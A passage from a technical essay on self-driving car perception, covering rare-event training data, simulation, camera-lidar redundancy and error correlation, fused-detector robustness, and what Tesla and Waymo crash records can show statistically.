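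| Jeon and colleagues | up to 200 hours | object positions and map | imitation network levels off after about 50 hours |

These plateaus begin at such different amounts of data that they cannot all reflect a limit of the driving task. They depend on the network, the training method and the test. None of the studies measures failures that happen once in a million hours, because a closed-loop test with a few hundred or a few thousand scenes would almost never contain one.

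### Choosing which data to add

Adding examples of a known weakness works much better than adding data at random. Zheng and colleagues' network handled two manoeuvres badly: leaving a main road for a side road, and joining a main road from a side road. They kept the training set at 2 million clips but included more examples of these manoeuvres. Increasing the examples of joining from 643 to 2,569 cut the error on that manoeuvre by 23%, and increasing the examples of leaving from 4,972 to 21,836 cut its error by 33%.

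According to the study's general curve, a 23% improvement in average error would take four times as much data of every kind, or 6 million more clips. The targeted approach achieved a 23% improvement for one manoeuvre with 1,926 clips. The first figure is an average over all situations, so the two are not quite comparable, but the difference is large enough to make mining for rare events worthwhile.

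Both Tesla and Waymo do this. Tesla's triggers select clips from its customers' cars. Waymo's AI "Critic" reviews its cars' behaviour on the road and in simulation, and Waymo combines the results with feedback from riders and local communities. Software then labels the selected recordings, and Waymo retrains the networks and tests them in simulation before release.

Mining changes the mix of the training data, but it cannot make events happen more often. The manoeuvre with 643 examples made up about one clip in 3,100. Even a fleet driving 4.4 million hours a day would meet a once-in-a-billion-hours event only about once every 227 days, and would need about 12 years to record it 20 times. If the triggers caught only half of the cases, it would take about 25 years. Some failures also give no sign a trigger could detect, such as when a car passes close to a pedestrian whom neither the network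 nor the driver has noticed.

Another gap in recorded driving is that nearly all the dangerous moments ended safely. *World models*, networks that predict what will happen after each possible action, therefore learn about danger mostly from cases in which somebody avoided a crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) finds that this makes them fail systematically in safety-critical situations, and trains a model intended to predict safe and dangerous outcomes equally well. Collecting more of the same driving would not correct the resulting error, which statisticians call bias, because the new samples would have the same gap.

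### Making the dangerous scenes artificially

Simulation can supply the missing crashes and near-crashes. Waymo writes that nobody can find every edge case on the road, and it runs tens of billions of simulated miles partly to test how its cars handle events before they encounter them.

Recent methods start from real recordings so that the results look like footage from a car's cameras. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) reconstructed 53 ordinary driving scenes and inserted another road user on a collision course, along with an example of how to avoid the crash. Of 1,060 attempts, 979 produced a physically feasible threat. Training on these scenes improved two end-to-end networks' planning in critical situations, but how much of the improvement carried over to closed-loop driving depended on the network.

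The 979 threats are also less varied than you might expect from their number, because they come from 53 places, with about 18 in each. A network can learn about dangerous movements from them, but much less about unusual objects, weather or roads.

*OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary videos from a single moving camera into matching views for all of a car's cameras, so a clip filmed by anyone could become training data. Networks trained on these views handled rare events better in closed-loop tests. The gain depended on how closely the added videos resembled those events, and adding videos without regard to their content was much less efficient. This agrees with the Li Auto experiment on real data.

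Choosing similar videos requires knowing which rare events matter, so simulation helps least with the unanticipated events that are Koopman's main worry. Simulation can also misrepresent how sensors behave, as the simulated rain did in Dong and colleagues' tests. A network could learn to handle artificial rain or pedestrians and still fail with real ones.

### Learning about rare things from other sources

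Some objects are rare on the road but common elsewhere. Few driving datasets contain a sofa lying on a motorway, but the internet has many pictures of sofas, and a network already trained on them needs fewer driving examples to recognize a sofa on the road. This may partly explain why BiT, the larger classifier in D'Amour and colleagues' tests, did twice as well as the standard one on objects in unusual positions, though its size may also have helped.

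Waymo similarly relies on its Gemini-based model for scenes far outside its driving data. The company says that such models are too slow to control a car and have too little spatial awareness to work alone. Large models are also too big to fit on a car's computer. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" networks, then using them to train smaller ones, which improve faster with scale as a result. This method could ease the limit that network size imposed in NVIDIA's experiment.

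Intermediate labels let a network learn more from the same driving data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz first made this argument in 2016, using the example of an unusual farm vehicle. Suppose such vehicles appear somewhere in view once in 100 hours and directly ahead once in 10,000 hours. A network that must detect every vehicle gets a useful example 100 times as often as one that learns only from steering and braking. If the noise formula in Mobileye's 2026 model held, the detection network would need 10,000 times less training, because the formula depends on the square of the frequency. Detection labels also avoid most of that noise because they have one right answer.

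In a Waymo study, Baniodeh and colleagues trained some networks only on the movements of other road users, then had them predict the path of Waymo's own car. The networks did this reasonably well, and ten miles of observing other road users improved predictions as much as two to three miles of the car's own recorded driving. All of the observations came from Waymo's vehicles, so data from elsewhere might help less.

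But a network can learn an intermediate task and make poor use of it. The Li Auto network also learned to predict maps, obstacles and the motion of other vehicles, yet its safety gains still slowed. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions affect its plans by altering its internal prediction of where another car would go. The planned path changed in 113 of 181 cases and stayed the same in the other 68, sometimes because it was already reasonable. When the alteration corrected a wrong prediction, the new plan was often safer.

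### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that safety-critical events are hard to learn because they are rare and driving scenes have a huge number of variables. They call this the curse of rarity. They do not consider the shape of the tail essential. This view is compatible with the calculations with $b$ because it concerns a different problem. The value of $b$ determines how much of driving a company has never recorded, while Liu and Feng ask how well a network can learn from rare events already in its data.

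Their main theorem is about single training steps, whose variance grows with $1/p$ when critical cases make up a share $p$ of the data. They describe this as exponential growth with rarity, but they define rarity as $-\log_{10}p$, so an event with a frequency of one in a million has a rarity of 6. Exponential growth in that number is only proportional growth in $1/p$. Averaging over $1/p$ times as many examples would cancel the effect but would take much more computation.

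The theorem also suggests that if ordinary data contribute nothing on average, developers can calculate each adjustment to the weights from the critical cases alone. This leaves the average adjustment unchanged and removes the extra variance. Liu and Feng did this in earlier work that trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously, a task in which software can easily identify the critical moments. They acknowledge that it is harder for other driving tasks because someone must first define and find the critical cases, which mining is an attempt to do.

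They also hope for models that generalize and reason better, and point out that people learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. That figure leaves out the many years a new driver has already spent learning how objects and other people move. Their third suggestion is to reduce the number of dangerous situations the system has to learn from, either by adding rules that make the car drive defensively or by installing sensors along the road. They warn that extra information can make decisions worse if it arrives late or complicates the software.

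The best experimental evidence against the curse comes from Zheng and colleagues, although they did not present it that way. They removed all examples of two kinds of situation from the training data: steering around an obstacle at highway speed, and waiting to make a turn. With 50,000 training clips, the network did worse in these situations than in similar ones it had trained on. With 2 million clips, most of the gap had closed, and the network's error around highway obstacles was lower than its error in some situations that were in the training data. The network had apparently combined what it learned from driving at high speeds with what it learned from passing obstacles slowly. Ordinary data can therefore teach a network about situations missing from its training data, contrary to the theorem's assumption that such data contribute nothing.

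This supports Tesla's approach, within limits. Both situations combined familiar parts in new ways, and an object unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test. The test also compared predicted paths with recorded ones, so it does not show that the car would have driven safely. *AutoAgent0* (2026) cites the Fail2Drive benchmark, in which driving networks did persistently worse on routes with unusual events than on matching ordinary routes.

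*AutoAgent0* tries to handle rare failures without retraining. It leaves the driving network unchanged and adds a second system that looks for signs of trouble and proposes a recovery, which a set of fixed rules must approve before it reaches the controls. The second system resembles Koopman's checker, and neither can help if the sensors recorded no trace of a pedestrian.

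## Does adding lidar to cameras remove rare failures?

Lidar can detect a pedestrian who left no trace in the camera data, so it can prevent some failures that retraining cannot. Adding a second system can make misses thousands of times rarer, or it may cut them by less than half, depending on how often the two systems miss the same people.

### The value of a second system

Suppose a camera system and a lidar system each look for pedestrians separately, and the car reacts if either finds one. The car then misses a pedestrian only when both systems fail. Let $p$ be the probability that each system misses a given pedestrian. Let $r$ be their error correlation, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the systems always fail together. For two yes-or-no events with the same probability, the correlation is

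$$r=\frac{P(\text{both fail})-p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, $1-p$ is nearly 1, and rearranging gives

$$P(\text{both fail})\approx rp+p^2$$

The table shows what happens if each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000.

| Error correlation ($r$) | Both systems fail | Reduction in misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000-fold |
| 0.01 | about 1 in a million | 99-fold |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | 10-fold |
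| 0.6 | 6 in 100,000 | 1.7-fold |

Unless $r$ is extremely small, it is roughly the share of the cameras' misses that the lidar also misses. At $r=0.01$, the lidar catches 99% of the people the cameras miss, but both still fail together about 100 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

Mobileye builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. It describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two systems' probabilities. That product is the $p^2$ in the formula, so Mobileye's description is approximately right only if $r$ is much smaller than $p$.

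### Networks often fail on the same inputs

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …?*, measured how often separately trained networks make errors on the same images, using small pictures of handwritten letters and CIFAR-10 photographs. Two networks trained on the same data had error correlations of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate halves of the data lowered the correlations to about 0.58 and 0.65. Changing one network's design or initialization method made almost no difference.

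Some pictures are hard for any network, which explains part of the correlation. To allow for this, the researchers sorted the pictures into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Even in the most uncertain group, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45. In the most confident groups, it was close to 1, so the networks nearly always shared the few errors they made. Some of those pictures may have had the wrong label.

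Gottschalk and colleagues also penalized networks during training for making the same mistakes as each other. A moderate penalty reduced the correlation to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy by almost a percentage point, from about 93.5%. A very strong penalty reduced the correlation below 0.3, but also lowered the networks' average accuracy from 91% to about 72%.

Giving the networks different views worked better. Five networks each received a flat picture of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25. All five still failed together on about 3% of digits, whereas independent networks with the same individual error rates would have done so on only about 0.1%.

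These are toy images, and each network was wrong on roughly 10% to 35% of them, far more often than a usable pedestrian detector would be. Gottschalk and colleagues write that their results do not directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Two views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and laser echoes, so the errors of real sensors could be less correlated. Berk (2018) leaves the dependence between errors of different sensor technologies to future work.

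Companies that use both sensors can measure the correlation $r$ for ordinary misses. If each system misses 1,000 of 100,000 labelled pedestrians, including 300 that both miss, $r$ is about 0.29. That figure would mostly reflect common difficulties, such as people half hidden by parked cars. The correlation in dust or against a low sun could be very different, and measuring it would require many recordings of those conditions.

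### Proving that two systems fail independently

Independence would also make testing much easier. Showing with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100 million takes about 300 million test cases without a miss. If the camera and lidar systems fail independently, engineers only need to show that each misses fewer than one in 10,000, which takes about 37,000 cases per system.

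In a similar calculation for fatal accidents in Germany, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that direct testing would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames, and that labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's economic output in 2019. With two independent systems, the lowest estimate falls to 52 million frames. If the two systems' errors have a correlation of only 0.01, it rises to 37 billion.

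The engineers would also have to prove that the correlation is low enough. With $N$ test cases, the uncertainty in a measured correlation is about $1/\sqrt N$. To show with 95% confidence that $r$ is below one in 10,000, they need

$$N\approx\frac{2.7}{(1/10{,}000)^2}=270\text{ million}$$

This is almost as many cases as the direct test requires, because the correlation depends on how often both systems fail together, and the direct test has to count those same rare failures.

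Mobileye's *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that a direct test would take over a billion hours of driving, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars. To avoid this much testing, it proposes relying on sensors whose errors are approximately independent. Berk, Kroll and colleagues likewise conclude in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors Considering Dependent Failures* (2017) that testing is feasible if the dependence between sensor failures is weak. Test drives alone cannot easily establish that, so the case for independence has to rest partly on what causes each system to fail.

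### What separate systems still share

Mobileye has also tried to keep its two systems separate during development. Its post on redundancy describes one test fleet that drives with only cameras and another with only lidar and radar. Gottschalk and colleagues' results suggest that separate training data help but do not make errors independent. Both fleets may still drive in the same cities and seasons. If the people or software labelling both fleets' data leave out anyone sitting on the ground, both networks will learn to ignore such people, even if the sensors recorded them clearly.

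Weather is another shared cause of failures. Suppose each system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 overall. The car encounters 1% of its pedestrians in heavy rain, but half of each system's misses happen then. In rain, each system therefore misses one pedestrian in 200. Even if the systems fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss one pedestrian in 40,000 in rain, or about one in 4 million overall. That is 25 times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, although the overall correlation between their misses is only 0.0024.

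Berk and colleagues point out that other causes of error last only a few seconds, such as a gust of rain, a poorly reflecting object or a low sun that blinds an optical sensor. These errors tend to persist through many measurements in a row, which makes them harder for software to discard than an error in a single measurement.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* accepts that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argues that the two sensors make different mistakes. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may detect a "ghost" where particles in the air reflect its pulses. A ghost would not stop the lidar from detecting a pedestrian the camera missed. But rain and fog also weaken the echoes from real objects, so lidar can miss people too. Radar works better in such weather but can be misled by metal objects, so its errors probably overlap less with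 the cameras' errors than lidar's do.

### Missed objects and false braking

A car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle also brakes for every sensor's false alarms. In a talk at the CES trade show summarized in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua said that with three sensors this rule makes unnecessary braking three times as likely. Mobileye's slides describe a majority vote as an alternative. Suppose camera, radar and lidar each miss an object once in 10,000 cases, raise a false alarm just as often, and err independently.

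| The car brakes if | Missed object | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| any sensor reports an obstacle | 1 in a trillion | 3 in 10,000 |
| at least two do | 3 in 100 million | 3 in 100 million |
| all three do | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a trillion |

The majority vote's low failure rate also depends on the sensors failing independently. If the failures of each pair of sensors had a correlation of 0.01, the vote would fail between one and three times in a million, roughly 30 to 100 times as often as with independent failures.

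A majority vote settles Musk's question about which sensor wins, at least for yes-or-no decisions. In Mobileye's example, the car follows the camera and radar if they agree and the lidar if they don't. Three different estimates of where the lane runs have no majority, so for such cases Mobileye uses a primary system, a fallback, and a "guardian" that checks whether the primary system's output is valid.

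*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) treats false braking as the less serious error, because it does not cause a crash if the drivers behind keep a safe distance. But many drivers follow too closely, and passengers will not accept a car that keeps braking unnecessarily. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before a system reports an object, but each system then misses more real objects. Keeping false braking at its old level therefore uses up part of the benefit of adding a second sensor.

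### When an extra input increases overfitting

Many systems, including Waymo's, combine sensor data inside one network instead of running separate detectors. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) found that networks with several inputs often do worse than a network with only the best one, even though they could ignore inputs that don't help. They trained networks on about 240,000 video clips to recognize 400 human actions from images, sound and optical flow (the apparent motion between frames).

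| Inputs | Accuracy on new clips | Best single input |
|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (images) |
| Images and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (images) |
| Sound and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (images) |

The combined networks usually fitted the training clips better than the single-input networks, so this was sample overfitting. It is the best evidence that adding a sensor can make a network perform worse even when the sensor works properly.

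However, the experiment with images and sound does not support the argument about input dimension. The network trained on sound overfitted most, although each sound input had 4,000 values and each video input had about 2.4 million. The combined image-and-sound network also had nearly twice as many weights as the image network. A version that merged the inputs earlier, with 37% fewer weights than the original combined network, did slightly better than the image network.

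Wang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to inputs that overfit at different speeds, so that no single training schedule suits them all. Their remedy gives each input its own training signal. For each one, they measure $G$, the fall in error on held-out data over a stretch of training, and $O$, the growth in the gap between held-out and training error. They then weight the input's signal in proportion to

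$$\frac{G}{O^2}$$

If images improve twice as much as sound and overfit half as much, they get eight times the weight. With weights updated during training, the network using images and sound reached 75.8%, which was 3.2 points higher than the network using images alone. The sound contained useful information that ordinary training had used badly. According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers have applied the method to detectors that combine camera images with lidar points.

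### Fused detectors with a damaged sensor

Combining sensors usually helps when both work properly. A harder test is whether a fused detector can rely on one sensor when the other fails. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) added simulated weather to the images, the lidar points or both in *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption from Fusion Strategy Perspective*. The table gives scores for medium-difficulty cars in KITTI under simulated heavy rain.

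| Detector | No rain | Rain in lidar only | Rain in images only | Rain in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv | 87.9 | 77.0 | 82.9 | 57.0 |
| FocalsConv | 85.5 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 37.7 |
| 3D-CVF | 78.9 | 49.0 | 77.9 | 48.1 |

When one sensor's data were damaged, VirConv used the other's to make up for much of the loss, but its score fell by 31 points when rain affected both. 3D-CVF had learned to depend almost entirely on lidar, so intact images barely helped when the lidar data were damaged. FocalsConv lost 22 points when only the images were damaged. This resembles the "sensor contention" Musk describes, except that here the damaged camera data caused the loss. The size of these losses is uncertain, because simulated rain hurt camera detectors far more than real rain did in Dong and colleagues' tests.

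Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiCorrupt*, tested five detectors that combine camera and lidar data on nuScenes, with ten kinds of simulated damage to the data. On average, the detectors kept 80% to 87% of their normal score. Darkness lowered scores by at most 7%, reducing the number of lidar beams lowered them by 21% to 37%, and rotating the sensors slightly out of alignment lowered them by 19% to 32%. Adding a second sensor introduces the alignment problem, because software then has to match the data from both.

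The most robust detector, CMT, was trained with one sensor's data randomly withheld. The next best, SparseFusion, detects objects in separate camera and lidar branches before combining the results. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two kinds of data early, kept only 58% of its score in fog. Beemelmanns and colleagues think withholding data during training helps, but they did not test this separately from CMT's other features.

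In a more extreme test, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, reduced the nuScenes lidar from 32 beams to one. BEVFusion, a widely used detector that merges camera and lidar features on a top-down map, fell from 68.5 mAP to 11.3, even though all six cameras were working. In a separate test, losing one camera reduced its score to 64.1. BEVFormer, which uses no lidar, scores about 41 on daytime nuScenes drives. The networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that BEVFusion with a one-beam lidar does worse than a good camera-only detector.

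Much of this weakness comes from training. With the lidar's view narrowed to 120 degrees, BEVFusion scored 22.0, while a version trained with narrowed views scored 41.5. The same training did not help TransFusion, which scored about 20 either way. TransFusion's candidate object locations come from the lidar points alone, so it cannot easily detect an object visible only in the images. Ding and colleagues designed a network that separates the information shared by the two sensors from the information specific to each. With one lidar beam, it scored 22.8, twice BEVFusion's score but far below that of a camera-only detector.

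They also simulated heavy fog, snow and motion blur in both sensors at once. In all three cases, BEVFusion lost more points with both sensors affected than the sum of its losses with each affected alone. In snow, for example, it lost 3.7 points with damaged lidar data, 5.5 with damaged images and 12.1 with both.

### What cameras add for rare objects

Lidar measures where an object is, but its points often do not show what kind of object it is. This matters for rare categories in nuScenes, such as children, strollers and emergency vehicles. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) and *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) scored detectors separately on common and rare categories. FOMO-3D combines cameras and lidar, while SemLT3D uses cameras alone.

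| Detector | Sensors | Common categories (mAP) | Rare categories (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | lidar | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| BEVFusion, lidar-only version | lidar | 72.5 | 10.6 |
| SemLT3D, small image network | cameras | 50.9 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D, large pretrained image network | cameras | 62.1 | 20.8 |
| BEVFusion | both | 75.5 | 12.8 |
| FOMO-3D, image network trained on driving data | both | 80.1 | 12.2 |
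| FOMO-3D | both | 79.9 | 27.6 |

Adding cameras to BEVFusion's lidar raised its rare-category score by only 2.2 points. FOMO-3D did much better because it uses OWL, an image detector trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text from the internet. Replacing OWL with a detector trained on driving images lowered FOMO-3D's score from 27.6 to 12.2, although the car still had both sensors. Most of the gain therefore came from training on data from outside driving, which is much easier to collect for images than for lidar scans.

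SemLT3D supports the same conclusion. Its training matches objects in the driving images with the internal features of CLIP, a network that learned from captioned pictures. With a small image network, this raised the rare-category score from 3.2 to 6.0. With a much larger pretrained network, the score reached 20.8, about 8 points higher than the version of BEVFusion that uses both cameras and lidar. The 10.17-point lead on rare categories that Vo and colleagues report is over the lidar-only version.

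These scores exaggerate the danger of lidar's weakness, because a detector can score low on rare categories even when it detects the objects in them. In one example from FOMO-3D, the lidar-only detector found a child but classified them as an adult, which counts as a miss in the child category. A car would normally brake for either, though the distinction can still matter for predicting what a child will do next.

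Lidar also helped locate objects. SemLT3D's larger version scored about 10 to 14 points below the lidar-only detectors on common categories, probably because it had to estimate distance from images. On a separate set of highway recordings reaching 230 metres, FOMO-3D raised the score for people from 58.4 with lidar alone to 68.7, but for vehicles only from 86.7 to 87.2. Adding cameras probably helped more with people because distant people return so few lidar points. FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car, but the paper suggests using it to label recordings or to train smaller networks.

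### Lidar used only in training

Developers can also use lidar to train a camera network, then sell cars without lidar. A test vehicle records images and lidar measurements together. Developers project each lidar point onto the image, which gives the pixel there a measured distance. The network learns to predict these distances from the images, so it no longer needs lidar once trained.

The labels are accurate but sparse. With the lidar described at the start, about 44 pulses hit the rear of a car at 50 metres. The same rear covers about 4,600 pixels in an image from Waymo's front camera, so a single scan would label only about 1% of them. Combining several scans can label more pixels if the software corrects for movement. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz write that Mobileye automatically produces labels for its description of the scene. They warn that this moves some hand-written code, and its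 bugs, from the car to data preparation, where the bugs may be harder to find.

They give no figure for how much the labels improve detection. Some indirect evidence comes from two camera detectors that Vo and colleagues tested with the same basic image network. BEVDepth, which learns distances from lidar, scored 15.4 mAP over all categories, compared with 13.3 for BEVDet, which does not. BEVDepth's average error in the position of detected objects was also lower, at 0.79 metres instead of 0.89. On rare categories, it scored only 0.1, compared with 0.0 for BEVDet. The two designs differ in other ways, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement. More accurate distances also do little to help a network recognize strollers if it has trained on very few of them.

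Training a camera network on distance labels from lidar may reduce its bias if it consistently places unusual vehicles too far away. These labels cannot replace a lidar on the car when a dark or overexposed image contains no trace of a pedestrian. Lidar may also get almost no points back from a wet black car, so the network would get few distance labels for such cars, even if they were clearly visible in its images. If a company then added lidar to the car as a backup, the camera network and the lidar could both have trouble with wet black cars.

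## What crash records can and cannot show about sensors

On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told Tesla's investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). According to *More On Robotaxis* (DSHR's Blog, 2026), he presented this as proof that cameras are enough. Waymo's supporters draw the opposite conclusion because its cars carry lidar and have driven about 700 times as far, with far fewer injuries than human drivers would have caused. These records are not enough to establish either conclusion.

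### What a clean record rules out

Suppose that crashes of some kind happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 95% confidence, a record of 380,000 miles without an event rules out only rates above one event in about 127,000 miles. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three.

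Driving 380,000 miles without an injury crash is a weak result. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the parts of Austin where it operates have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or one about every 308,000 miles. A driver with that crash rate would have a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

Tesla also chose what counts as "notable". *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts three crashes a month involving driverless Teslas from May to July. Some were clearly not Tesla's fault. EVwire's *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (2026) describes two from mid-June to mid-July in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi. But without a definition of "notable", nobody can compare Tesla's rate with anyone else's. A month without an at-fault crash is even less informative if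 few cars are running, as Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* pointed out about an earlier report.

### The two fleets in 2026

| Fleet and period | Miles | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, no human driver, 2020 to June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 183 injury crashes, 3 of them with a serious injury or death |
| Tesla, with safety monitor, June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 crashes of any severity |
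| Tesla, no monitor, January to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 crashes of any severity |
| Tesla, no monitor, January to 18 October 2026 | 3.1 million | no injuries or airbag deployments, by Tesla's account |

The Waymo counts are calculated from the percentages and differences on Waymo's data hub, updated in September 2026. The figures for Tesla's monitored cars come from Fortune (2026), and their mileage is partly an estimate. Motorhead counted the 24 driverless crashes in reports to NHTSA. The last row comes from DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), a software-generated summary of Tesla's first robotaxi safety report.

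Tesla and Waymo report on different schedules, so comparisons of their figures can easily mislead. In October, Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest" after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin, by 438,000 driverless miles a week to 406,000. Lambert (2026) explains in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that the chart compared Tesla's latest week with Waymo's average for April to June. Across all cities, Waymo averaged 3.90 million miles a week in that quarter, while Tesla drove 558,000 in its best week.

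On 2 December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether these included supervised driving. They probably did, because to go from 3.1 million driverless miles to 10 million in just over six weeks, Tesla would have needed to average nearly twice as many miles per week as in its best week up to October.

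Tesla's driverless robotaxi crashes show no sign of having risen faster than mileage, although the counts are small. Crashes jumped from three a month to nine in August and six in September, and Motorhead argues from this that the robotaxis are becoming less safe. But the fleet was growing quickly. It passed a million driverless miles in early September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026), and had nearly doubled that by the end of the month. The robotaxis had roughly one crash per 50,000 miles up to the end of July, one per 60,000 in August and one per 150,000 in September.

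Reports differ on whether anyone was hurt. Motorhead lists a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital, while Tesla reports no injuries up to 18 October. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* may explain the difference. It reports eight crashes in two months involving the Cybercab, Tesla's two-seat robotaxi. The two crashes with injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver on board, and the four in driverless service were at about 8 km/h or less.

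Tesla's October figures are much stronger evidence than its July claim. The company estimates that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over the same distance, which is close to what Waymo's Austin benchmark implies. If Tesla had none, the upper limit on its rate, by the rule of three, is a third of the human rate. If the disputed crash counts, the limit rises to about half. A camera-only fleet can evidently avoid most injury crashes where and when Tesla operates.

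The same figures cannot show which company is safer. Waymo has had 0.52 injury crashes per million miles in Austin. At that rate, Tesla would average 1.6 injury crashes over its 3.1 million miles, with a 20% chance of having none.

The crash records also show little about how well the cars detect people. Tesla reports that its driverless cars have not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. At the average rate for human drivers across Waymo's cities, people driving 3.1 million miles would injure about 1.8 pedestrians and cyclists, counting one per crash, and would have about a one-in-six chance of injuring none.

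### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo announced on 24 September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. On its data hub, Waymo groups the injury crashes by type and includes them regardless of who was at fault.

| Injury crashes to June 2026 | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
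|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

All these differences are too large to be due to chance. Rear-end crashes fell least, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind. Waymo has also had fewer head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, 9 instead of an expected 13, but that difference could be due to chance.

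The pedestrian and cyclist rows matter most for perception. Waymo had 7 pedestrian crashes, so the expected number over the same distance could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14. That is still far below 93, but the range is too wide for comparing sensors. Suppose Tesla's pedestrian injury rate were known exactly and were double Waymo's observed rate. That would mean about 14 such crashes in 271 million miles, and the difference could still be due to chance.

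The human benchmark has weaknesses too. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo cannot adjust it for time of day. The cities in the comparison get hardly any snow, so the record provides no evidence about the condition in which Tampuu and colleagues' lidar networks did worst.

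Koopman, quoted on DSHR's Blog, notes that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is without passengers. A robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one person the other half has, on average, a third as many people on board as a taxi that carries a driver all the time and a passenger half the time. It would therefore injure fewer occupants even if it crashed just as often. This objection does not apply to pedestrians and cyclists, whom Waymo's cars also injure much less often. The blog itself argues that Waymo should be compared with professional drivers, who may crash less than average, but the evidence for that is poor so far. A July 2026 report from Hunter College in New York compared Waymo unfavourably with the city's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, but its safety analysis was withdrawn within days because of discrepancies in the city's data.

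### Deaths are still too rare to compare

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND applied the same calculation to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need

$$\frac{3}{1.09}\times 100\text{ million}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

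without a single death. Measuring a death rate to within 20% would take far longer. It requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded in their abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* reprints, that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026, but its cars had already been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. If each crash killed one person and there have been no more deaths since, Waymo would need about 578 million miles in total to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. At its spring 2026 pace, it would reach that total around the start of 2028.

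Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley quoted in the same blog post, notes that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is a worse rate than American drivers' one death per 80 million miles. That comparison is unfair to Waymo. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, this would be counted as one crash in 200 miles in the national figure, but as one in 100 under Waymo's method, which includes only its own car's miles. Two events are also too few to establish a rate, since they are compatible with anything from one fatal crash in 18 million miles to one in 500 million.

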